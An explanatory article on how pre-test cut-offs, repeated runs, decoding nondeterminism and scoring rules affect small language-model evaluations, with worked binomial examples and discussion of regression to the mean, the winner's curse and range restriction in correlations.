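# How Cut-offs, Repeated Runs and Partial Credit Affect Small Evaluations of Language Models

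## What a score from a small evaluation measures

To evaluate a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, someone gives it a list of questions, marks the answers and reports a number. The questions and the marking method together make up a benchmark, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the word. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, but many have far fewer because good questions are expensive to write and check. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and works through a tool-use benchmark with only 20 questions.

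A model's score depends on which questions the evaluation contains, how many times the model attempts each one, and what rule turns the answers into points. A score of 65% means 65% on these twenty questions, over three attempts at each, under this marking rule. The choice of models does not change any individual model's score, but it does change statements about the group, such as the average, the ranking or the gap between the best and worst scores.

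### The running example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a few language models do calculations with decimal answers, such as 3.72. Each model first takes a pre-test of ten questions, with one attempt at each. Only models with at least six correct answers go on to the main evaluation, and the final table omits the rest. Six is the cut-off, also called an inclusion threshold. The remaining models answer twenty new questions three times each, which makes sixty answers per model. One attempt by a model at one question is a run, which some researchers call a trial. The scoring rule turns each answer into a number, usually between 0 and 1.

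The cut-off is mostly meant to reduce cost. The pre-test takes ten answers per model and the main evaluation sixty, so the pre-test reduces the total number of answers if it excludes more than one model in six. Also, when a model fails nearly every question, the evaluator learns little except that the test was too hard for it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, names cost control as one of three principles for designing an evaluation. It recommends a small trial before the full evaluation but gives no rule for excluding models based on that trial. A ten-question score depends a good deal on luck, so the models that pass the cut-off will, as a group, tend to score lower on a second test of equal difficulty, an effect called regression to the mean.

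Evaluators repeat questions because scores vary by chance. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred model, reports running every benchmark three times because chance variation in a single result can mislead when two models perform about equally well.

Partial credit is meant to make scoring fairer to answers that are nearly right. If the correct answer is 3.72, exact matching gives zero to both 3.70 and 370, though the first probably comes from rounding too early and the second from a more basic mistake. Exact matching is still the norm. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 81.3% used it at least in part, while 20.9% used some form of scoring with partial credit. An evaluator who wants to reward near misses has to choose a tolerance, which sets how close an answer must be to earn credit.

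### Validity, reliability and comparability

A score is valid if it supports the claim that someone makes from it. A score on twenty questions about percentages, for example, does not support a claim about numerical reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues describe a real case, AIME, an American mathematics competition that is also used as a benchmark. It forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it calculates with large or awkward numbers.

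Such mismatches can be hard to see from the questions alone. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The accuracy score on one benchmark, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias, but it ranked the models more as reasoning benchmarks did than as other bias benchmarks did. This is reason to suspect that the score measures something else, but not proof, since "bias" may mean several things. In some cases, benchmarks with the same scoring format also agreed with each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did, which suggests that the scoring rule itself can affect a ranking.

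A score is reliable if it would come out the same again. A model that gets 70% on Monday and 55% on Tuesday, on the same questions, has an unreliable score. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high to show that a perfectly reliable measurement can still be wrong. But if the readings jump about at random, no single reading supports much of a claim, so a score needs some reliability to be valid.

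Two scores are comparable only if the answers were marked by the same rule. A score of 65% under exact matching cannot be ranked against a score of 70% under a rule that accepts errors of up to 5%. The International Network says that the marking should always be the same for every model, but that the prompt and settings need not be if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. An evaluator who wants to compare models under identical conditions must also keep the prompt and settings the same.

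The three properties do not always occur together. An evaluator could run each of the twenty questions a hundred times and get an extremely repeatable score from questions that have little to do with the claim.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder selects one token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the decoder usually draws at random in proportion to these probabilities and that the chosen token joins the input for the next step, so one different draw early in a calculation can change the later steps and the final number. A setting called temperature controls how often the decoder selects a token other than the most likely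 one.

A model's answers to the same prompt still vary in practice at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. They vary because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in running these models, their total depends on which two are added first. If two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order and change which one the decoder takes.

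On *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues argued in September 2025 that the order of the additions changes with the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. Batch size, they explained, varies with how busy the server is. A popular earlier explanation was timing, meaning which of a chip's many processors happens to finish first. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, had accepted the timing explanation but found the new argument convincing.

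*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, November 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model made the same 32,640 token choices three times, twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two runs alone matched on every token. In the batch, 320 tokens (about 1%) changed when the model ran in bfloat16, and none changed in a 32-bit format. A single changed token can alter everything after it. If these changes were independent, a 70-token answer would have about an even chance of containing at least one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated texts differed somewhere between running alone and running in a batch, before the model was fine-tuned to reduce the problem.

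Runs that produce different text may still reach the same answer, so the variation in scores matters more for an evaluation than the variation in text. Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores varied at temperature zero across twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was about 9 percentage points for one reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, and under 2 points for a model of similar size that does not reason at length. With 32-bit numbers, accuracy on those problems did not vary for either model.

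Someone who rents a model over the internet controls none of this. Hydari and Iqbal also list other sources of variation on the provider's side, such as request routing and model version changes. A model that searches the web will also find pages that have changed since the last attempt. Some providers do not offer a temperature setting at all. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip-design benchmarks, notes that reasoning models do not accept a fixed temperature.

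Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can also change what the evaluation measures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions. Suppose that a model's chance of being right is spread evenly across the questions, from one third to certainty. Its expected score is then two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if its chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below, so its expected score rises to three quarters. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone unless the evaluator wants to study the model's behaviour at the new setting.

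Recent repetitions of small evaluations show roughly how much scores vary between runs. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, repeated its tasks five times with ten model set-ups. The average score on the main 28 tasks had a typical standard deviation of only 1.3 points, but 49 of the 280 combinations of set-up and task switched between pass and fail at least once. Total scores vary little partly because these switches cancel out and partly because most tasks never switch. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and on some attempts but not others for the remaining two. The Jais 3 team found that nearly 90% of its results varied by less than a point, and that the benchmarks with the largest swings tended to be small. One with 100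 questions had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

### One set of results, two questions

A model that scores consistently on repeated attempts at the same questions might not do equally well on another twenty. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on exactly the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider set of similar questions that the test is meant to represent.

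Model A, one of the models in the running example, answers the same twenty questions in three runs, and for now each answer is marked either right or wrong. It gets eleven questions right every time, five wrong every time, two right in two runs, and two right in only one run. That makes 39 correct answers out of 60, or 65%. It might have scored 70% on the first run alone and 60% on the second.

The 65% is the natural estimate of both accuracies, but it may be further from one than from the other. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated score and the quantity it estimates. As a rule of thumb, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. If one repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

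For benchmark accuracy, the twenty questions are fixed and only the variation between runs matters. Sixteen of the questions showed none, so the standard error is small. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator has to allow for the possibility that another twenty questions might have been easier or harder. Following Miller, the standard error is then the standard deviation of the model's twenty per-question averages (0.44) divided by the square root of twenty.

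| What the evaluator asks | Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well does Model A do on these twenty questions? | Benchmark accuracy | 65% | 3.3 points | 58% to 72% |
| How well does Model A do on questions of this kind? | Generalized accuracy | 65% | 9.8 points | 46% to 84% |

The upper row is relevant to a company that needs exactly these twenty calculations done every week. A claim that Model A is good at decimal arithmetic has to rest on the lower row, which supports it only weakly.

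Treating the sixty answers as sixty separate pieces of evidence gives a standard error of 6.2 points, which is wrong both for new problems and for the fixed set. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this error on real data from 16 models, each run five times on 99 programming problems. Treating every answer as separate evidence produced intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set. With intervals suited to new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, also notes that two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while their generalized accuracy remains too uncertain to tell them apart.

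The relationship between the two standard errors depends on how much results vary between questions and how much they vary between runs of the same question. NIST's researchers compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent across repeated runs of the same question, but some questions were much harder for them than others. On questions about logical validity, difficulty varied less from question to question, and the models were less consistent on each one. The researchers call these the between-question and within-question parts of the variance, and the formula that combines them determines how much extra runs can help.

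The intervals in the table use the rule of 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a large number of questions, and twenty is too few. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that intervals of this type are too narrow in small tests. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The rule fails completely for scores of 0% or 100%, because the standard error is then zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. For a single run per question, marked right or wrong, Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which extends from about 84% to 100% for a model with twenty right answers out of twenty.

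The calculation for generalized accuracy also assumes that the evaluator drew the twenty questions at random from the wider set of questions, which evaluators seldom do. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own test used the most recent problems on a programming site, and they call it an idealisation to treat those problems as a sample from a wider population. If the evaluator in the running example wrote all twenty questions in one afternoon, the questions probably resemble each other more than decimal problems in general do, and even the interval from 46% to 84% may be too narrow.

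## How a noisy pre-test decides which models are included

The pre-test in the running example has ten questions, each run once, so its scores are even less certain than those of the main evaluation. For a model that gets 60% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error on a ten-question test is about 15.5 percentage points. Readers can see and question the uncertain scores in the main evaluation, but the table omits models that fail the pre-test.

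### Cut-offs, format checks and shortlists

The evaluator sets the cut-off of six in advance, and the scoring rule determines which decimals count towards it. Each model passes or fails on its own score alone, so all of them may pass, or none.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, used cut-offs to find models that can judge other models' answers, for example by deciding whether an answer is harmful. They tested 30 models on shortened versions of eight datasets, with about 30 items in each. They scored the models by F1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls with both false alarms and misses. Small models needed at least 0.85, and larger or commercial ones needed more than 0.9. The cut-off was lower for small models because they are cheaper and faster to run. The researchers also removed some models that were slow or whose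 providers blocked harmful content, which left 12.

The researchers had already reduced 37 models to 30 with a format check. To pass, a model had to give its verdict in a standard machine-readable form in at least 90% of its replies to 15 items, whether or not the verdict was right. Gemini 1.5 Pro had trouble with the format, but the researchers did not want to lose a leading model so early and adapted their program to read its faulty replies. Exceptions like this are easier to defend if the evaluator decides on them before seeing which model needs one.

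Without a format check, a cut-off can exclude a model for bad formatting rather than weak ability. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tested 25 models on four-choice questions about buildings, such as which photograph matches a floor plan, and counted unreadable replies as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Only 24% of its replies contained a valid answer, but about 72% of those were correct. It would almost certainly fail a pre-test with a cut-off of six out of ten, and the evaluator could not tell why from the score alone.

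Some evaluations select models on practical grounds only, so luck with the questions doesn't affect which models are included. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) started with 100 models and kept the 71 that met requirements such as an error rate below 5% and a reply within 120 seconds. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), 15 of 21 registered models completed the evaluation, and the other six failed checks on things such as the provider's service and the reliability of responses.

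A shortlist keeps a set number of the best models, whatever they scored, so a model's place depends on its competitors. *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, tested its candidates on five cases and kept two models. It dropped one model because it refused to write out its reasoning step by step, and three others because their performance seemed redundant beside that of a model it kept. The study had good reason to limit the number of models, since the full evaluation took 1,000 hours of experts' time. But five cases are too few to show much about performance. If each case were marked right or wrong, a model with a true success rate of 50% would equal or beat one with a rate of 80% about one time in four.

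### How often six out of ten lets the wrong model in

Let p be a model's true success rate, the share of all questions of this kind that it would answer correctly in the long run. If the evaluator draws the ten questions independently from that wider set, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k correct answers is

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. The chance of passing is the sum of these terms for k from 6 to 10. For a 50% model, all 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely and 386 of them have at least six right, so the chance is 0.38.

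| True success rate | Chance of passing | Average pre-test score of models that pass | Expected final score if the pre-test is half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.17 | 6.4 of 10 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 6.6 of 10 | 58% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 7.0 of 10 | 65% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 7.4 of 10 | 72% |
| 80% | 0.97 | 8.1 of 10 | 81% |

A model with a true accuracy of 50% passes the pre-test more than one time in three, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% fails it about one time in seven. If five models each have a true accuracy of 70% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 56%.

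In practice the models' results are not quite independent, because all the models answer the same ten questions. An easy set admits several weak models together, and a hard one excludes several good ones. Running the same ten questions again does not help much. Model A in the running example gave the same result in all three runs on sixteen of its twenty questions, so a second attempt at its pre-test would mostly repeat the first, including the effect of any luck in which questions were chosen.

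More questions make the pre-test more reliable. With forty questions and a cut-off of 24, a 50% model passes 13% of the time and a 70% model 94% of the time. A 60% model still passes only 57% of the time, because its true rate is exactly at the cut-off, and no realistic number of questions would make its result predictable. The longer pre-test would also defeat its purpose in the running example, because it needs forty answers per model and the main evaluation needs sixty, so it would save money only if it excluded more than two-thirds of the models.

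Decisions near a threshold can be unstable even with hundreds of questions. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) sorted 20 models by whether their expressed confidence indicates which answers are right. After each of 452 two-choice questions, the model kept or withdrew its answer, and fixed thresholds determined whether the model was rated valid, indeterminate or invalid. Cacioli repeated the sorting on 1,000 random halves of the questions. Only six of the 20 models received their original rating at least 90% of the time, and one, Gemma 3 1B, did so in 27% of the halves. Cacioli claimed in the paper's first version, from April 2026, that the ratings were stable with 100 to 150 questions, but withdrew that claim in the corrected version of November.

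An accuracy cut-off may be more stable than Cacioli's tiers for the same number of questions, because the tiers depend heavily on a model's wrong answers, and half of the models made fewer than 35. Still, each half of the question set had 226 questions, and the least stable models were those close to a threshold or with too few errors to classify firmly.

### Why the models that pass do worse next time

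Suppose the evaluator tests equal numbers of models with true success rates of 50%, 60% and 70%. Those that pass average 7.1 out of 10 on the pre-test, but their true success rates average 62.5%, so they would get about 6.3 right on ten new questions. Those that fail average 4.2 on the pre-test and would get about 5.6 right on new questions. The two groups differ by 29 percentage points on the pre-test, but their true success rates differ by only about 7.

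Models that pass a noisy pre-test tend to score lower on the next test, even though the models have not changed. A high score reflects both ability and luck, and only the ability carries over. Through the same regression to the mean, models that failed would tend to score higher on a second test, but the evaluator does not see this because they never take one.

In the running example, the twenty questions of the main evaluation are new, so luck on the pre-test does not affect the final score. It would if the evaluator saved ten questions by counting the pre-test as half of the twenty. With one run per question, a 50% model that passes would then average 6.6 correct answers on the pre-test and five on the ten new questions, for a score of 58%. The last column of the table shows that the weakest models gain most. A 50% model and a 70% model that both pass would appear 14 points apart on average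 instead of 20. If the evaluator later added a model without a pre-test, its score would not be inflated, so it would look worse than it should beside the others.

Running the ten questions again and counting only the new answers would remove only part of the excess, because a model that happened to get favorable questions would keep that advantage.

A similar selection produced a large false effect in SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can load. Each cell, a pairing of an agent set-up with a task, had at most three runs with skills and three without. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) held out one run of each kind and used the others to select the cells in which the agent scored at least 0.8 without skills. In the runs used for selection, skills appeared to lower the score in these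 cells by 16.1 points. In the held-out runs, the difference was only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1. The cells had qualified partly because their runs without skills happened to go well, and their runs with skills had not been selected in this way.

When Zhang and Long selected cells because skills seemed to hurt in them, the average loss was 56.2 points in the selection runs and 9.9 in the held-out runs, with an interval that excludes zero. More than four fifths of the apparent harm disappeared, but some persisted, so a result that shrinks on new data need not be pure noise.

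The researchers also tested a practical rule that loads the skills only if the agent scores below 0.8 without them. Replayed on the same runs, the rule beat always loading the skills by 2.9 points, but on held-out runs it did so by only 0.1 points. They then randomly shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills", so that skills could have no effect, and the rule still seemed to gain 4.5 points. To explain this, they give the example of an agent with a true success rate of 0.7 in both conditions. It succeeds in all three runs without skills about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and each time it gets a perfect score under the rule.

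### The winner's curse

Selecting the best of several models creates a similar distortion, known as the winner's curse: the best of several noisy results tends to overstate itself, because luck helps to decide which one comes first. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. They studied systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small set of questions. Rearranged slightly, the formula is

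average overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

Here e is the standard error of each candidate's score, leaving out any error that all the candidates share, and s is the standard deviation of their true abilities. κ depends on the number of candidates and is 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The formula assumes that abilities and errors are both normally distributed. If the candidates are all equally good, the overstatement is κ times e. If they differ widely, it almost vanishes, because ability rather than error then mostly decides which candidate scores highest.

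Suppose the true abilities of the models in the running example have a standard deviation of 10 points. With a standard error of 15.5 points, the highest of four pre-test scores exceeds that model's true ability by about 13 points on average, and the highest of sixteen by about 23. In the main evaluation, using Model A's standard error for new questions of 9.8 points, the highest of four scores is still about 7 points too high on average. These estimates are somewhat too large because the models answer the same questions and so share part of their error.

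A cut-off can have this effect even when candidates aren't competing with each other. Hu and Tang consider a single candidate whose true value is one standard error below the acceptance threshold. If it is accepted anyway, its measured value is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. A 40% model is in almost this position in the pre-test, and the 2.4 extra correct answers in the table equal 1.56 of its standard errors.

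Hu and Tang's model matched real runs well on average. For the first change that a system accepted, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the observed figure was 9.1. In individual settings, its predictions were off by several points in either direction. Over a whole run, these overstatements accumulated because the system kept reusing the same questions. The final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

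Public leaderboards have a milder form of the problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top scores on 14 of them were too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The two largest estimates came from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. But estimates also differed between two customer-service benchmarks that each had 114 tasks and the same number of models. The estimate was 2.2 points for one and 0.2 for the other, where a single model was clearly ahead with 98%. As a check, the researchers picked the leader on a random half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. The average error was 2.4 points before their correction and 0.7 after it. They calculate that a benchmark needs about four times as many tasks to halve the overstatement. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found a consistent upward bias when researchers tune a model's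 set-up on a benchmark and report the winning set-up's score on that same benchmark.

The variant that scores highest in a small screen may be no better than the rest. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, describes three attempts to improve a small coding agent. Each time, the most promising variant led the original in a screen of 48 tasks, by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points. On new tasks, the first two variants each scored about 0.4 points below the original. The third still led by 4.1 points, but this was not enough to pass the statistical test that Nguyen had fixed beforehand. Nguyen estimates that if five variants were all exactly as good as the original, the highest-scoring one would lead it by 2.4 points through luck alone. Nguyen recommends keeping such screens small and using them to catch broken variants and break ties, because ranking the variants reliably would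 take about nine times as many runs.

### New questions for the models that pass

To avoid inflated scores, evaluators can use the pre-test only to decide which models continue, and compute the final score from different questions. Hu and Tang tested this on their self-improving systems with 64 unused questions. The average bias in the reported improvement disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. Because 64 questions are few, that error is still about as large as many of the improvements.

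Biskupski and Kleber used the full datasets in their second stage, including the items from the first. The smallest dataset had only 34 items, so they had already used nearly all of them to choose which models went on. They report that scores dropped slightly across all the models, as regression to the mean predicts. The drop might have been larger on completely new items.

Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026) used separate images for each stage of *NeuroVLM-Bench*, which tests how well models that accept images can diagnose neurological disorders from brain scans. They used 30% of their 29,538 images to reduce 20 models to 11, another 45% to reduce those to six, and the remaining 25% for the final comparison. They state that their conclusions are conditional on the models that passed the earlier stages.

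That condition matters because separate data protect only the scores of the models that remain. If the first stage wrongly excluded a good model, no later result could reveal it. Chance was much less likely to cause such a mistake here than in a ten-question pre-test, because the first stage used almost 9,000 images. But the final stage added a new version of the prompt with twenty labelled examples, which improved the diagnoses of several models. The 14 excluded models were never tested with this prompt, so nobody knows whether one of them would have improved more than the six that were.

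In the running example, about 15% of the models with a true accuracy of 70% fail the pre-test, and using new questions also doesn't bring them back into the evaluation. New questions can't correct the effect of these exclusions on averages and correlations across the group either.

The evaluator can make wrongful exclusions rarer by lowering the cut-off. If the cut-off is only meant to avoid collecting sixty answers from a model that fails nearly everything, four out of ten is enough. A 10% model then passes about 1% of the time and a 70% model 99% of the time, but a 50% model also passes 83% of the time.

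Another option is to give models with four or five correct answers a second chance on ten new questions, again with a cut-off of six. The share of 70% models that fail then drops from 15% to 3%, but the share of 50% models that pass rises from 38% to 55%. Either change makes sense if losing a good model is worse than evaluating a weak one, which is usually true when the evaluator wants to find the best model. A strict cut-off is easier to justify when the main evaluation takes a lot of work, as with the 1,000 hours of experts' time in *CLExEval*. Whichever rule is used, the evaluator can publish the excluded models' pre-test scores without further testing, so that readers can see which ones missed the cut-off by one answer.

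### Screening questions instead of models

Evaluators also use pre-tests to select questions, and luck affects that selection too. Parikh and García del Castillo y López generated 2,200 candidate questions for their building benchmark and gave them to four strong models. They treated a question as difficult if at most two of the four answered it correctly, which left 1,013. Two reviewers then checked each of the 354 questions in the final set. A question may pass such a screen because it is hard or faulty, or because the models happened to guess wrong.

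The researchers checked how much of the difficulty was real using the models that had taken no part in the screening. These got 28.7% right on the questions that none of the four screening models had solved, 41.4% on those that one had solved and 59.0% on those that two had solved. If the screening results had been due only to luck, the three figures would be about equal, so the difficulty largely carried over to other models. However, the first figure is based on only 33 questions and is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

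The published numbers also suggest some regression to the mean. In the screening, the four models together gave 565 correct answers to the final 354 questions, an average of 40%. Three of the four appear in the final ranking, where they alone gave 645 correct answers to the same questions. Different prompts or image processing could explain part of the rise, but some rise is expected because the questions were selected for these models' failures on them.

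Collecting new answers from the models used for screening corrects for bad luck in the screening runs, but the final set still contains a disproportionate number of questions that are hard for those models. They may therefore rank too low compared with models that were not used to choose the questions.

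## What leaving out weaker models does to the conclusions

Leaving out weaker models could change claims about the models as a group or about the questions, even if the pre-test made no chance errors and exactly the models with a true success rate of at least 60% entered the main evaluation.

### Averages and apparent difficulty

If nine models have true success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, their average is 50%. The four that pass the pre-test cut-off average 75%, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from 80 percentage points to 30. It is accurate to report 75% as the average for models that passed the pre-test, but not for language models in general, because even these nine average only 50%.

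A cut-off pushes an average in one direction because the models it removes are all weak. Removing models at random makes the average less precise but doesn't push it in one direction. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks by quality, tested the effect of random removal on its ranking. Even with 60% of the models removed, the new ranking of benchmarks had a correlation above 0.92 with the original.

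A cut-off also makes questions look easier. If the four strongest models solve a question and the other five do not, its success rate is 44% among all nine models but 100% among the four that pass the cut-off. An evaluator who sees only the 100% figure might delete the question as too easy, although it perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones.

One way around this is to define difficulty by the ability a question demands instead of the share of models that solve it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did so for whole benchmarks, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

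score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In principle, D stays the same whichever models take the test. In practice, the estimate needs models on the steep part of the curve. The researchers think that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models did well on them. A cut-off can cause the opposite shortage, with no models left that find the questions hard. Four models are far too few to fit such a curve, so in the running example the evaluator can only report which models the success rate refers to.

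### Why correlations shrink

Suppose the evaluator also has coding scores and wants to know whether models that calculate well also code well. The usual measure is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no linear relationship. A cut-off on calculation scores usually lowers r, an effect called range restriction.

To see by how much, measure both abilities in units of their standard deviation among all models. The best straight line for predicting coding from calculation then has slope r. It accounts for r² of the variance in coding, and the remaining 1 − r² is scatter around the line. Let u be the standard deviation of calculation among the included models, divided by that among all models. After the cut-off, the line accounts for only u²r², because calculation varies less. The scatter is still 1 − r², since choosing models by calculation brings none of them closer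 to the line. The new correlation is the square root of the share of variance that the line accounts for:

r' = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If ability is normally distributed and the cut-off keeps the top half of models, the standard deviation of ability among those models is 0.60 times that of the full set (u = 0.60). A correlation of 0.80 in the full set then falls to 0.48 / √(0.36 + 0.23), or about 0.63. If the cut-off keeps only the top quarter, u is 0.49.

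| Correlation among all models | If the top half passes | If the top quarter passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Universities face the same problem when they check whether an entrance exam predicts later grades, because only admitted applicants have grades. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people it selected.

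If the evaluator knows both spreads, the formula can be reversed to estimate the correlation among all models. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give this reverse version, which goes back to the psychologist Thorndike. With r' for the observed correlation, it is

r = (r'/u) / √(1 + r'² × (1/u² − 1)).

Both versions assume a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every level of ability. Pfaffel and colleagues note that the corrected figure is usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one even when these assumptions partly fail. An evaluator who keeps the excluded models' pre-test scores can estimate u.

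*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation that may have been restricted in this way. Among 34 frontier models, the most capable of their time, scores on a software-engineering benchmark had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If selecting models by software score had halved the spread of those scores, the correlation among all models would be about 0.90. GPQA scores were about half a point higher for each extra point on the software benchmark. Under the formula's assumptions, selection on the software score doesn't change this slope on average, so an evaluator who has to use a cut-off can report the slope along with the correlation.

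The formula does not always fit real models. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) sorted 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard by their average on six benchmarks. For groups of 500 models with similar averages, they calculated how many independent directions the six scores effectively had, where 1 means that all the benchmarks rank the models alike. The result was 2.65 for the weakest models, 1.40 for the upper middle and 2.52 for the strongest, compared with 1.66 for all the models together. The strongest models' scores agreed less across benchmarks than those of the whole population, as range restriction predicts, but the upper-middle group's scores agreed more. The relationship between abilities seems to change along the range, so a correction that assumes the same linear relationship throughout may be quite inaccurate.

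*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also found strong agreement between benchmarks within a selected group of models. The average rank correlation between twelve benchmarks was 0.79 across 96 frontier configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting. Zhu compares this with 0.73 in an earlier study of 591 models from a broader population. The two studies used different benchmarks, so the comparison does not measure the effect of selection, but it shows that benchmarks can still be highly correlated when only strong models are included.

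The correlation among all models can also be misleading. Kearns (2025) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size predicts benchmark scores so well that the "capabilities" extracted from those scores are often proxies for size. A correlation of 0.80 between calculation and coding may mostly reflect larger models being better at both. To find out whether the two abilities are related apart from size, an evaluator would need to compare models of similar size, which a cut-off on accuracy does only roughly.

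With a handful of models, chance matters more than any of these effects. If two abilities are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation in a sample of five models will still be at least 0.88, positive or negative, one time in twenty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) searched for the benchmark that best predicted each of 132 others. It attributes some of the very high correlations between unlike benchmarks to the particular models sampled, and one of its predictions used only five models.

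### Correlations that selection creates

If the formula's assumptions hold, a cut-off on one ability weakens its correlation with another but cannot reverse it, whereas a cut-off on the sum of the two abilities can reverse it.

Suppose the ten-question pre-test contained five calculations and five questions about reading a text. To reach the cut-off of six, a model with five correct calculations needs only one correct reading answer, while a model with one correct calculation needs five. If every combination of scores from 0 to 5 is equally common, the correlation between the two skills is zero across all 36 combinations but −0.5 among the 15 that reach the cut-off. A reader of the final table might conclude that training models to calculate harms their reading, though the pattern comes entirely from the cut-off.

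For two abilities with normal distributions and equal spread, the correlation after such a cut-off is

r' = [(1 + r)u² − (1 − r)] / [(1 + r)u² + (1 − r)],

where u now refers to the spread of the sum. The term 1 + r reflects how much the sum varies between models, and 1 − r how much the difference between the two abilities varies. The cut-off reduces only the variation in the sum. If it keeps the top half, a correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.53 and one of 0.30 becomes −0.19. Any correlation below 0.47 turns negative.

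Statisticians call this collider bias. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) treats it as a form of sample selection bias and warns against drawing causal conclusions from data selected on an outcome. Evaluators risk this bias whenever they choose models by an average over several skills, or by a general reputation that depends on them.

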